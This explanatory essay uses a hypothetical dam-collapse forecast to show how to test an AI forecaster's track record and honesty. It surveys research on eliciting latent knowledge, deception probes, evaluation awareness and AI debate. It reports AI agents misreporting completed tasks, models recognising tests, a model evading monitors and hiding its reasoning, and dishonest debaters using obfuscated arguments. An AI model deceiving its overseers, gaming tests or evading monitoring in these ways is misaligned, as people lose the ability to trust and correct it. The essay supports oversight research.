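Twelve cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the engineers can estimate how many they need. Suppose they want to know how often the system misses a danger, and they define a miss in advance as a collapse within 18 months at a dam the system had called safe. If the true miss rate is r, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1%, that chance falls to about 5% after 300 cases (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049).

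If there are no misses in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing at least one miss would have been more than 95%.

| Independent cases without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

A system with no misses in 30 cases could therefore still be missing almost one danger in ten. With a single miss, the engineers would need about 475 cases, instead of 300, to show that the miss rate is below 1%.

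Checking whether the system's 60% forecasts come true about 60% of the time takes fewer cases than ruling out a rare mistake. If a calibrated system has given each of 100 independent events a 60% chance, between 50 and 70 of them should happen in about 19 out of 20 such records. With only 20 events, the range is 8 to 16, or 40% to 80%. With a record that small, the engineers could not reliably tell a calibrated system from one whose 60% forecasts come true only 45% of the time.

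These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but one flood can damage every dam on a river. Suppose the 300 forecasts cover 30 rivers with ten dams on each. If all ten dams on a river always have the same outcome, the engineers have only 30 independent cases, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 10%.

Dams on the same river are usually related but not identical. A common way to estimate the equivalent number of independent forecasts is to divide the total number of forecasts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number in each group and ρ measures how strongly misses in the same group are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

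| ρ for dams on the same river | Independent cases that 300 forecasts are worth | Upper bound if there are no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

If ρ is 0.5, the engineers would need 1,650 forecasts on 165 rivers to bring the bound back down to 1%. Forecasts about more dams on the same 30 rivers would help very little.

Clustering can also make a system look worse than it is. According to Astral Codex Ten, some experts think the many underestimates of AI progress should count as one large mistake, because advances in different AI abilities tend to happen together. If they are right, a long list of missed forecasts is weaker evidence of a lasting bias than it appears.

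Scoring past forecasts can also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of questions about American politics and the economy in 2025, many of which depend on who won the 2024 election. To simplify, suppose 100 answers depend entirely on an election that is a coin toss. A system that gives each event its true probability of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Another system gives 90% to everything that would follow from one party's victory. It scores 0.01 if that party wins and 0.81 if it loses. Its average, 0.41, is much worse, but half the time it will easily beat the first system. A government that compares several systems on these questions and picks the one with the best score will probably pick one that bet heavily on the winner and got lucky.

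Large trading gains can also come partly from luck. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in the market's history, according to the Hindustan Times. Skill may well have contributed, but the most successful of many traders will usually have been lucky too. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing systems over several separate periods so that one election or epidemic can't determine the whole result.

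### When the answers leak into the test

The government can't wait 18 months for 300 new forecasts to resolve. A faster option is a backtest, in which the engineers ask the system about past events while trying to limit it to what people knew at the time. They can run hundreds of these tests in a day, but information about the outcomes can reach the system accidentally.

The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a system that knows it is taking the test in 2025, and that the question has resolved, can deduce that she died before turning 100. They also found a dataset in which every question had resolved by January 2024, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The answer had to be yes, because a no could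 not be confirmed until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another dataset were trivial for a similar reason.

The dam's engineers could easily make this mistake by asking whether various dams would collapse before 2035 and keeping only the questions that have already resolved. Every dam left would be one that collapsed. They should use only questions that could have resolved either way by now.

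Questions written from old news reports have a related problem, because newspapers seldom report that nothing happened. Paleka and colleagues found that even simple programs could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one such dataset by exploiting patterns in how they were written. Some questions were so specific that nobody would have asked them beforehand, such as whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. A test built from news about dams would similarly include too many dams that failed.

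Search engines are another source of leaks. Many forecasting systems search the web, and their developers try to exclude anything published after the date of the test. But the dates on web pages are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize awarded that October. Even when pages are dated correctly, their ranking can reveal later events. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, the city's virology institute appeared prominently, although it became widely known only after the Covid-19 pandemic began. A search for a dam that later collapsed might bring up an obscure inspection report for the same reason.

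The answer may also have been in the system's training data. Developers usually state a date after which a model has no knowledge, but Paleka and colleagues show why that date is unreliable. One version of GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its limit and answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its limit was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November. It might have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. It is safer to use only events that happened after the model's release, and to check that the developer has not since added newer facts to its instructions.

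Developers can also fit a system too closely to past questions. The Hindustan Times describes start-ups that give their AI a snapshot of old data, then change its instructions and rerun the same questions as often as they like. This helps them find mistakes, but after enough attempts, some of the improvement will apply only to those questions. The engineers should therefore keep their own test questions hidden from the developer.

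Paleka and colleagues show that the strong results others have reported are hard to trust while leaks remain possible, but they do not prove that leaks account for those results. Live forecasts avoid most of these problems, and the engineers can collect some within weeks by having the system predict readings at hundreds of other dams. To test forecasts over longer periods, they could use unpublished inspection records. They would give the system each dam's readings up to a certain date and ask what happened over the next 18 months, including both dams that stood and dams that failed. Removing the names would not be enough if the system could recognise a famous failure from the dam's height and the valley's shape.

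## Finding out whether the system reports what it predicts

A system that forecasts well can probably also predict which of its answers people will be able to check. It could build an excellent record by answering those truthfully and still misreport its forecast for the dam.

### Why correct readings can't expose a misleading forecast

Suppose the engineers start with a 50% chance that the forecast is sound, a 40% chance that it is mistaken and a 10% chance that it is misleading. These figures are invented, like the others about the dam. As before, each of the three early predicted instrument readings has a 90% chance of coming true if the forecast is sound and 50% if it is mistaken. A misleading system understands the dam as well as a sound one and has no reason to lie about the gauges, so its predicted readings also come true 90% of the time.

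| | Sound | Mistaken | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of three correct readings | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.729 |
| Starting share × chance | 0.3645 | 0.0500 | 0.0729 |
| Share after three correct readings | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Share after ten correct readings | 83.2% | 0.2% | 16.6% |

Dividing each product in the third row by their total, 0.4874, gives the shares after three readings. The chance that the system is misleading the engineers has risen from 10% to 15%, even though it has got every answer right, because the readings make an honest mistake less likely and both of the other explanations more likely.

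A sound forecast was five times as likely as a misleading one at the start, and no number of correct readings changes that ratio. These readings can therefore never raise the chance that the forecast is sound above 5/6, or about 83%. The limit depends on the starting probabilities. An engineer who initially gave the forecast a 50% chance of being sound, 20% of being mistaken and 30% of being misleading could never get above 62.5%. To get above the limit, the engineers need a test that a misleading system would fail more often than a sound one.

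### Eliciting latent knowledge

In a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, including things that the people asking can't observe. They called this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

The standard example, which the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also uses, is a diamond that people watch through a camera. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a film of it in front of the camera, and the AI works out that the diamond is gone. Asked whether the diamond is still there, a "direct translator" reports what the AI has worked out and answers no, while a "human simulator" works out what a person watching the camera would believe and answers yes. If people reward the answers that look right to them, both get the same reward whenever people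 judge correctly, so the rewards alone can't show which one the training has produced.

A human simulator could give the engineers a misleading forecast even if it had no goal that the breach would serve. It would report the risk they would estimate themselves from the gauges and the documents. The 60% is slight evidence against this fault because it surprised the engineers, and a system that tells people what they would believe anyway should seldom surprise them.

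Forecasting systems also have an advantage here, because developers can score most forecasts against events instead of human opinion, but this does not remove the problem. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two results about systems that learn from an evaluator's feedback. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a pattern the system can learn, a system capable enough to earn the best possible reward in every situation will learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting its own belief. The same may happen even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in situations that training left out.

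The second result assumes that the training method uses only the system's behaviour and doesn't tend to favour an honest system over an equally capable dishonest one. It shows that such training can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. Real training may well favour one over the other, though nobody knows which. Friedl and colleagues worry about cases like the dam, because a breach would leave the 60% forecast untested.

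In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for solutions. The center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but found a counterexample to each of the main approaches. One approach starts from a series of thefts in which the screen goes up faster each time, until it goes up between two frames of the film. A direct translator's answers would hardly change between the last two thefts, while a human simulator would switch abruptly from "gone" to "still there", so developers could penalise abrupt changes. The center objected that an AI might store its knowledge in something like sentences, where adding "not" is a small change inside the AI but a large one in the world. A direct translator's answers would then change abruptly too. The center wanted methods that would work in the worst case it could imagine, which is a very strict standard, and a method that fails it might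 still work on the systems people build.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers then tested ways to help an auditor guess the secret. The techniques that worked best in all three settings involved writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model finish it.

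Others have tried to train models to be more forthcoming. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes adding an alternate persona that reports what the model knows. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, then asking it to answer as it would for an ideal one. These methods are promising, but nobody can look up the system's private estimate for the dam to check their results. Cywiński and colleagues could tell when an auditor had found the secret in their experiment because they had planted it themselves.

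### Asking the question without its context

If the system is overstating the risk of collapse to bring about the breach, it may answer differently when it doesn't know that its answer could lead to one. The engineers can put the dam's readings in a file with those of 30 other dams, remove the names, and ask in a new conversation how likely each one is to collapse within 18 months if left alone. They don't mention the government or the proposed breach.

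Suppose the system now gives this dam 8% instead of 60%. The system may have been misleading the engineers, or the file may have left out something important, such as the rock under the valley. To find out how much missing details matter, the engineers can ask about each of the other 30 dams twice, once in the file and once in a full briefing that proposes no drastic action. If the two answers differ by more than 20 points for only one of the 30, the test's false-alarm rate is roughly 3%, and missing details probably don't explain the 52-point gap.

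In the closest recent experiment, *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox. Each task had two versions, one of which added pressure to mislead the user, such as a threat to the agent's future use or a tool that stopped working. An AI judge compared the agents' reports with the record of what they had done.

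In one task, agents had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One agent admitted this. Another made a text file with the label's filename, emailed that instead, and told the user it had sent the printable label. The dishonest agent received a higher score for completing the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deceptive reports, but the judge found none by Claude Opus 5 in the cases it could decide.

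These results show that some current models mislead users without anyone asking them to, and that the rate varies widely between models. They don't show how well the engineers' version of the test would work, because Zhang and colleagues could compare each report with a log of the agent's actions, and there is no such log of what a system really predicts. Zhang and colleagues also caution that differences between the two versions are hard to attribute to the pressure, partly because an agent can finish a task without encountering that pressure.

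A misleading system could pass this test in two ways. It might identify the dam from the readings and repeat the 60%. Or its training might have rewarded alarming answers so consistently that it exaggerates with or without the context. The engineers are more likely to catch this second kind of exaggeration in the system's track record.

### Comparing stated probabilities with choices

The engineers can also offer the system bets. A bet that wins 2 points if the dam collapses and loses 1 if it stands is worth taking if the chance of collapse is above one in three. A system that reports 60% but turns the bet down is acting as if the risk were much lower.

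In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), Smolin and Wilder tested whether models' choices match their stated probabilities. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case they asked a model 16 separate questions, three about how likely the event was and 13 that called for a decision, including bets at four different odds.

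They then used a model's answers to some of the questions to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent. When the researchers described the choice as a bet, these models often needed a higher probability before they would act. A weak system may therefore turn down a bet on the dam because of the wording, which would make the refusal a false alarm.

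Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in an earlier study, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked models for the probability that a patient was ill and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability contains all the model's information about the patient, adding the diagnosis shouldn't improve predictions of who is really ill. But it did improve them to some extent in all 16 combinations of four models and four medical tasks. Adding the diagnosis reduced the average squared error by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

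The models had no obvious reason to lie about the patients, so a rule that treated every such gap as deceit would probably have raised a false alarm in all 16 cases. The engineers should look for a large gap, such as when a system reports a risk of 60% but its choices imply 5%. Yamin and colleagues also warn that a sophisticated enough system could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

In both studies the stakes existed only in the prompt, so the models neither gained nor lost anything by their choices. Developers could make the stakes real by using the points as reward in training, but that might not deter a system from lying about the dam. A system that puts the risk at 5% expects to lose 0.85 points by taking the bet above (0.05 × 2 − 0.95 × 1) if the bet is settled. But if taking it helps persuade the government to breach the dam, the bet will never be settled and the system will lose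 no points by lying.

The engineers could instead offer the system bets on something they can measure whatever the government decides, such as the strength of the concrete at the base. The system would then lose points by lying if its false forecast depended on a false account of the concrete. It might still accept the loss if it valued the breach more than the points.

### Reading the system's internal states

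A probe is a small program that reads the numbers inside a model as it works. Researchers usually train it on examples of honest and dishonest answers until it can tell them apart. For the dam, the engineers can't read the model's internal states from its answers, so the developer would have to run the probe or give them access.

Researchers often measure probes by their AUROC, which is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen dishonest answer a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes in a 2025 study scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on strategic deception that they had not been trained on.

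Probes can do much worse on unfamiliar material. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites work in which the probes' average performance across four models fell to 0.376 on subjects outside the probes' training, after developers had trained the models further. At that level, a probe usually rates an honest answer as more suspicious than a dishonest one.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated why this happens. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, which answered factual questions both as themselves and as characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of eight earlier probes failed to pick out the falsehoods, especially when the researchers placed the true and false answers under the same instructions to play a character.

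The researchers suspected that the probes were detecting something that usually goes along with honesty. In one test, they asked for 7 + 6 and told the model to put the answer in square brackets. They then compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. A probe that actually detects obedience will rate "[11]" as more honest. The other two tests separated truth from how likely an answer was and from what a character believed. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests, but a new probe that the researchers trained on more varied examples passed them all.

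Better training examples have also helped in other studies. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), probes trained on several writing styles averaged about 0.98 on styles left out of training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that probes trained only on obedient settings scored near zero, while those trained on both obedient and deceptive settings got a perfect score.

Developers could therefore train a probe to check the forecasts about the dam by telling the system to falsify some of its forecasts about other dams. A lie that the system tells on instruction might be represented differently inside it from a lie that serves its own goal. *The Truth Was Never Gone* found an apparent difference between instructed lies and lies that a model had learned through reward. It is mildly encouraging that this difference did not reappear in other families of models.

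To interpret a single alarm, the engineers need to know how many lies the probe catches and how often it raises a false alarm, which they can't work out from an AUROC alone. Zhang and colleagues give both figures for the everyday tasks in AgentDecept. The table applies them to the dam after three correct readings, when the chance that the forecast is misleading is 15%.

| False alarms | Deception caught | Chance of a misleading forecast after an alarm | Chance after no alarm |
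|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 56.8% | 83% | 7% |
| 1% | 18.9% | 77% | 13% |

An alarm would be strong evidence at either setting. At the first setting, no alarm would raise the chance that the forecast is sound from 75% to 82%. It would also raise the highest chance that further correct readings could bring us to, from 83% to 92%. At the second setting, no alarm would be very weak evidence, because the probe misses four lies in five.

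These calculations assume that the rates would be the same for the dam, which is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues' probes read a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of what the lying agents had done, rather than reading the agents themselves. The engineers should also decide beforehand which answers to test. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, a probe that checks 300 honest answers will raise about six false alarms, and someone who already distrusts the system could easily treat one of them as proof of a lie.

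### When the system can tell that it is being tested

All these tests are less useful if the system can recognise them and behave well until they are over. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test, for 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model in the study scored higher than its older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, which means that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one about 89% of the time.

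The models were answering a direct question, so these results don't show how often they think about being tested when nobody asks. Other evidence suggests they sometimes do. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming (cited by Li and colleagues). Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later.

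Models may also detect that they are being tested without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could tell tests from real use in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in each model. Li and colleagues also describe several experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to this awareness and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. A system may therefore behave well in a test partly because it is being tested.

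The engineers can make the real request harder to recognize by having the same officials write it and the rehearsals, in the same format and with equally serious stakes. Even small differences in style could reveal which request is real. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, about 11% of the variation in how test-like a conversation seemed came from which model had written the replies. If the system can't tell the real request from the rehearsals, it can't lie about the dam without risking the same kind of lie in a rehearsal, where the engineers may be able to catch it.

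Reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers can show whether it suspects it is being tested, or whether its private estimate differs from the one it reports. This method has become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning is less likely to include incriminating information, and in some tests the model evaded the company's monitors.

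The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. They show what the model can do under pressure but don't show that it hides its reasoning in ordinary use. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The company nevertheless concludes that developers need ways to check a model that don't depend on its written reasoning. If the dam system's reasoning puts the risk at 5% and its report gives 60%, the engineers have strong grounds to distrust the report. If the reasoning also gives 60%, they learn much less, particularly if the system has information indicating that people will read its reasoning.

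## Having AI systems argue the forecast before a judge

If a system's written reasoning may not show what it really predicts, the engineers can ask a second AI system to attack the forecast. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this procedure as a way to train AI. Each system states its answer, the two take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

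The central claim of "AI safety via debate" is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to make a whole story fit the facts, and an opponent can refute it by finding one place where it doesn't. The paper presents this as a claim to be tested by experiment, and it may be true of some questions and false of others.

The engineers would use debate to examine a single forecast, not to train a system over thousands of questions. The debate works only if the second system really tries to win. A copy of the first system could argue the other side, but it would probably have the same blind spots.

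### Narrowing a dispute until the judge can check it

Suppose a debater claims there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. The judge can't count them all, but can ask the debater for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and the opponent says which. The debaters then split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

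Irving and colleagues use a similar example to explain a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a problem requires. They imagine a judge whose work may grow only moderately (polynomially) as questions get longer. Alone, this judge can confirm an answer that comes with a short proof. By watching a debate between perfect players, the judge can settle any question a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computer would need exponentially long to do so.

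Real debates don't meet the conditions for this result. The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a good move, that the judge makes no mistake in the final check, and that the debaters can't fake the evidence they reveal.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six pixels chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9% if the dishonest debater had to name a false digit at the start, but only to 74.4% if that debater could change its answer during the debate. The engineers should therefore have both systems write down their probabilities and main reasons before the debate begins.

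### A debate that ends at a gauge

In a hypothetical debate about the dam, system A defends the 60% forecast and system B puts the risk at 33%. Breaching the dam is worth its $10 billion cost if the risk is 60%, but at 33% it would prevent an average loss of only about $7 billion. The table shows how the dispute narrows.

| Point in dispute | System A's position | System B's position |
|---|---|---|
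| Risk of collapse if the government leaves the dam alone | 60% | 33% |
| Reason for the gap | High pressure under the base triples the odds of collapse | The pressure is normal, and the rest of A's calculation is acceptable |
| Whether the pressure has risen | The average of the six gauges is 25% higher than last year | Five gauges show no change, and gauge 4 alone has risen by 150% |
| Whether gauge 4 is right | It sits above weak rock, where pressure would rise first | Its reading jumped on the day a technician replaced the sensor |

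An engineer can now lower a second instrument into the same hole. System A wins if the reading matches gauge 4's, and system B wins if it shows normal pressure. The judge doesn't need to know how pressure under a dam leads to collapse, or to review the evidence that the two systems agree on.

But the risk might not be 33% even if system B wins, because both systems accepted that the crack in the dam triples the odds. The judge never examined that claim, and it could be wrong. The engineers could hold several debates and require the opponent to attack a different part of the calculation each time.

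### A dispute that no instrument can settle

Suppose system B instead accepts every reading but puts the risk at 6%, because it gives a leaning dam a much lower chance of breaking than system A does. No dam of this design has ever leaned so far. System A cites three older dams that leaned and broke. System B replies that those dams stood on softer rock, and cites a concrete dam that leaned half as far and survived. The judge would need to know what makes a leaning dam break to decide which cases are comparable, and that is what the two systems disagree about. More rounds would produce more comparisons of the same kind, but no question that an engineer could settle by taking a reading.

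Irving and colleagues give the simpler example of a coin flip whose result nobody reveals. Two systems can't usefully debate whether the coin landed heads. They suggest that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that the ignorance is justified. If both systems concede that the evidence fits any figure from 5% to 80% for the last step, the government at least learns that the 60% depends on a guess. But the judge has to demand good reasons for such an admission, or the debaters could plead ignorance about everything.

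Chance events also cause a problem, because splitting a calculation in half works when each step has one right answer, but the dam's future depends partly on the weather. A dishonest debater could describe a collapse after three great storms, each with a 10% chance of happening in its season. The judge might find each storm plausible, although the chance of all three is only one in a thousand if they are independent. Irving and colleagues left open how to debate processes like this.

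Debates about probabilities also need a different way of choosing the winner. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and one debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the overconfident debater wins 98% of the time. In *Debate update*, which describes tests with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano solved this by using a proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, the overconfident debater scores about 0.02 more than the other when the claim is true but 5.3 less when it is false, which averages to about 0.09 less. The judge can apply the rule only after learning whether the claim is true, so it would help with gauge 4 but not with the leaning dam.

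### How often judges reach the right answer

According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), an early study by Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. Another early study, by Kenton and colleagues (2024), found that without a hidden text, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question without one. The dam is closer to the case without a hidden text, where debate was less helpful, because the engineers can read the same files as the systems, even if the systems understand them better.

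Carro and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most of the public. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic, and everyone chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading. The researchers also tried AI judges. The table gives some of the results.

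| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, one human judge | 41% | 58% | Yes |
| One AI arguing for one answer, human judge | 51% | 49% | No |
| Debate, human group vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% | Yes |
| Debate, GPT-5.2 as judge | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Debate, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 85% | 79% | No |

Debate helped people who started with false beliefs, while a single AI adviser did not, but the human judges were still wrong 42% of the time. If judges are equally likely to err in either direction, a verdict in favour of the dam forecast is about 1.4 times (0.58 ÷ 0.42) more likely if the forecast is sound than if it is unsound. That likelihood ratio is lower than the 1.8 for one correct instrument reading in the earlier example and the roughly 1.9 that the weighted vote would have.

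Confidence was a useful signal of accuracy. Judgments made with at least 85 out of 100 confidence were right 75% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 3, but only 28% of judgments reached that level. Discussion among the judges after the debate had no measurable benefit. The engineers should probably have several people judge separately and combine their votes, rather than ask a committee to agree.

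*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that the judge's starting beliefs mattered. In its experiment, debates about disputed Covid-19 claims improved accuracy by 15.2% among judges with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% among sceptics. An engineer who has already decided that the dam is safe may therefore be hard to persuade, even with a good argument.

A judge may also be too weak to follow two experts attacking each other's arguments. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with having two models work through their disagreement step by step. The cooperative method gave the weakest AI judge a 6.3% advantage over debate, but two stronger judges did slightly better with debate. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that an AI judge's performance in debates improved with its general ability, while the performance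 of the side trying to deceive it stayed about the same. But it also found that every oversight method it tested succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes.

The questions in Carro's experiment had known answers. The closest evidence for real forecasts comes from *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), in which models discussed their forecasts cooperatively, without a judge. Discussion among different models improved their average logarithmic score by 0.020 to 0.022, or about 4%, but discussion among three copies of the same model did not improve the score.

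It is less clear whether the debaters should have the same evidence. In that study, the improvement was statistically significant only when all the models had the same information. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) instead gives models different information. It cites a proof that, in a simplified model of discussion, talking doesn't raise expected accuracy if everyone starts with the same information. The engineers could try both arrangements on past cases.

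An earlier study by Carro and others, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), used subjective questions, which have no agreed answer. It found that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe. This is mildly encouraging, since a system defending a forecast it doesn't believe may be at a disadvantage. But the judge was an AI, and the researchers describe their measure of the models' beliefs as relatively weak.

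### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even a careful judge can fail if the honest debater can't locate the error in the other side's argument. In debates about physics questions, Barnes and Christiano (2020) found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose system A gives a 200-step argument for a false conclusion, and one step is wrong. System B has good evidence that the conclusion is false but doesn't know which step is wrong. If the judge has time to check ten steps at random, the chance of finding the error is 5%. System B can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound 200-step argument, and the judge would see much the same thing in both cases.

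A dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where the error is. Barnes and Christiano describe a debater choosing several claims, each of which is probably true if the desired answer is right but only about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, five of them have only about a 3% chance of all being true, yet each may seem reasonable.

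The complexity result avoids this problem by assuming unlimited computing power, which would let the honest debater find any error. Real debaters have limited computing power and can give only limited explanations. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in something without being able to write a proof that a layperson could check. The dam system may have learned to recognise failing dams from thousands of examples. If so, it could be right about the dam but have no short argument that would win a debate.

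In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest system can win with a realistic amount of computing. However, the debaters have to write out a complete argument that people could check, and for the dam that argument might be far too long.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that avoids writing out everything. One system, the prover, splits its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and splits that claim in turn. At the end, a person judges a claim small enough to check. The prover earns points when it is right about the direction of an error, and it earns more for larger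 errors.

Suppose the prover offers ten claims, one of them false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably choose a true claim, for which the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides another flaw among ten smaller claims, the estimator's error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that neither system can find.

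With this reply to obfuscation, an honest prover can win reliably only if it knows whether the smaller claims are true and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in those claims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a few bad studies won't change the majority. An argument that needs all ten of its claims to be true is less stable, because a 1% chance of error in each could give the conclusion up to a 10% chance of error.

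The estimator needs somewhat more computing power than the prover. The theoretical upper bound on its computation grows roughly eightfold with each extra claim in a step, so each step can contain only a few claims. The guarantee applies to average results over many questions, not to the answer to any single one. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in an earlier version of the main theorem.

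If an honest prover has only unstable arguments, the method rejects its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, because it avoids accepting false claims. For the dam, this failure could be disastrous, because the rejected warning might be sound. The engineers should treat a defeat as weaker evidence against the forecast if the system's argument depended on every claim in a long chain being true.

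### Training a system to be honest through debate

Developers could also use debate before the dam question arises, to train the forecasting system to tell the truth. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, set out what this would require in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company, and depends on four claims:

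1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small while people use the system.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim would fail if the system withheld winning arguments to keep training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out. The second claim requires human judgments good enough to reward correct answers. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that even a few judging errors can cause a large error in what a system learns. Extra rounds may help with weak judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), training with a weakened AI judge and an added rebuttal reached nearly the same accuracy as training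 with a normal judge and no rebuttal.

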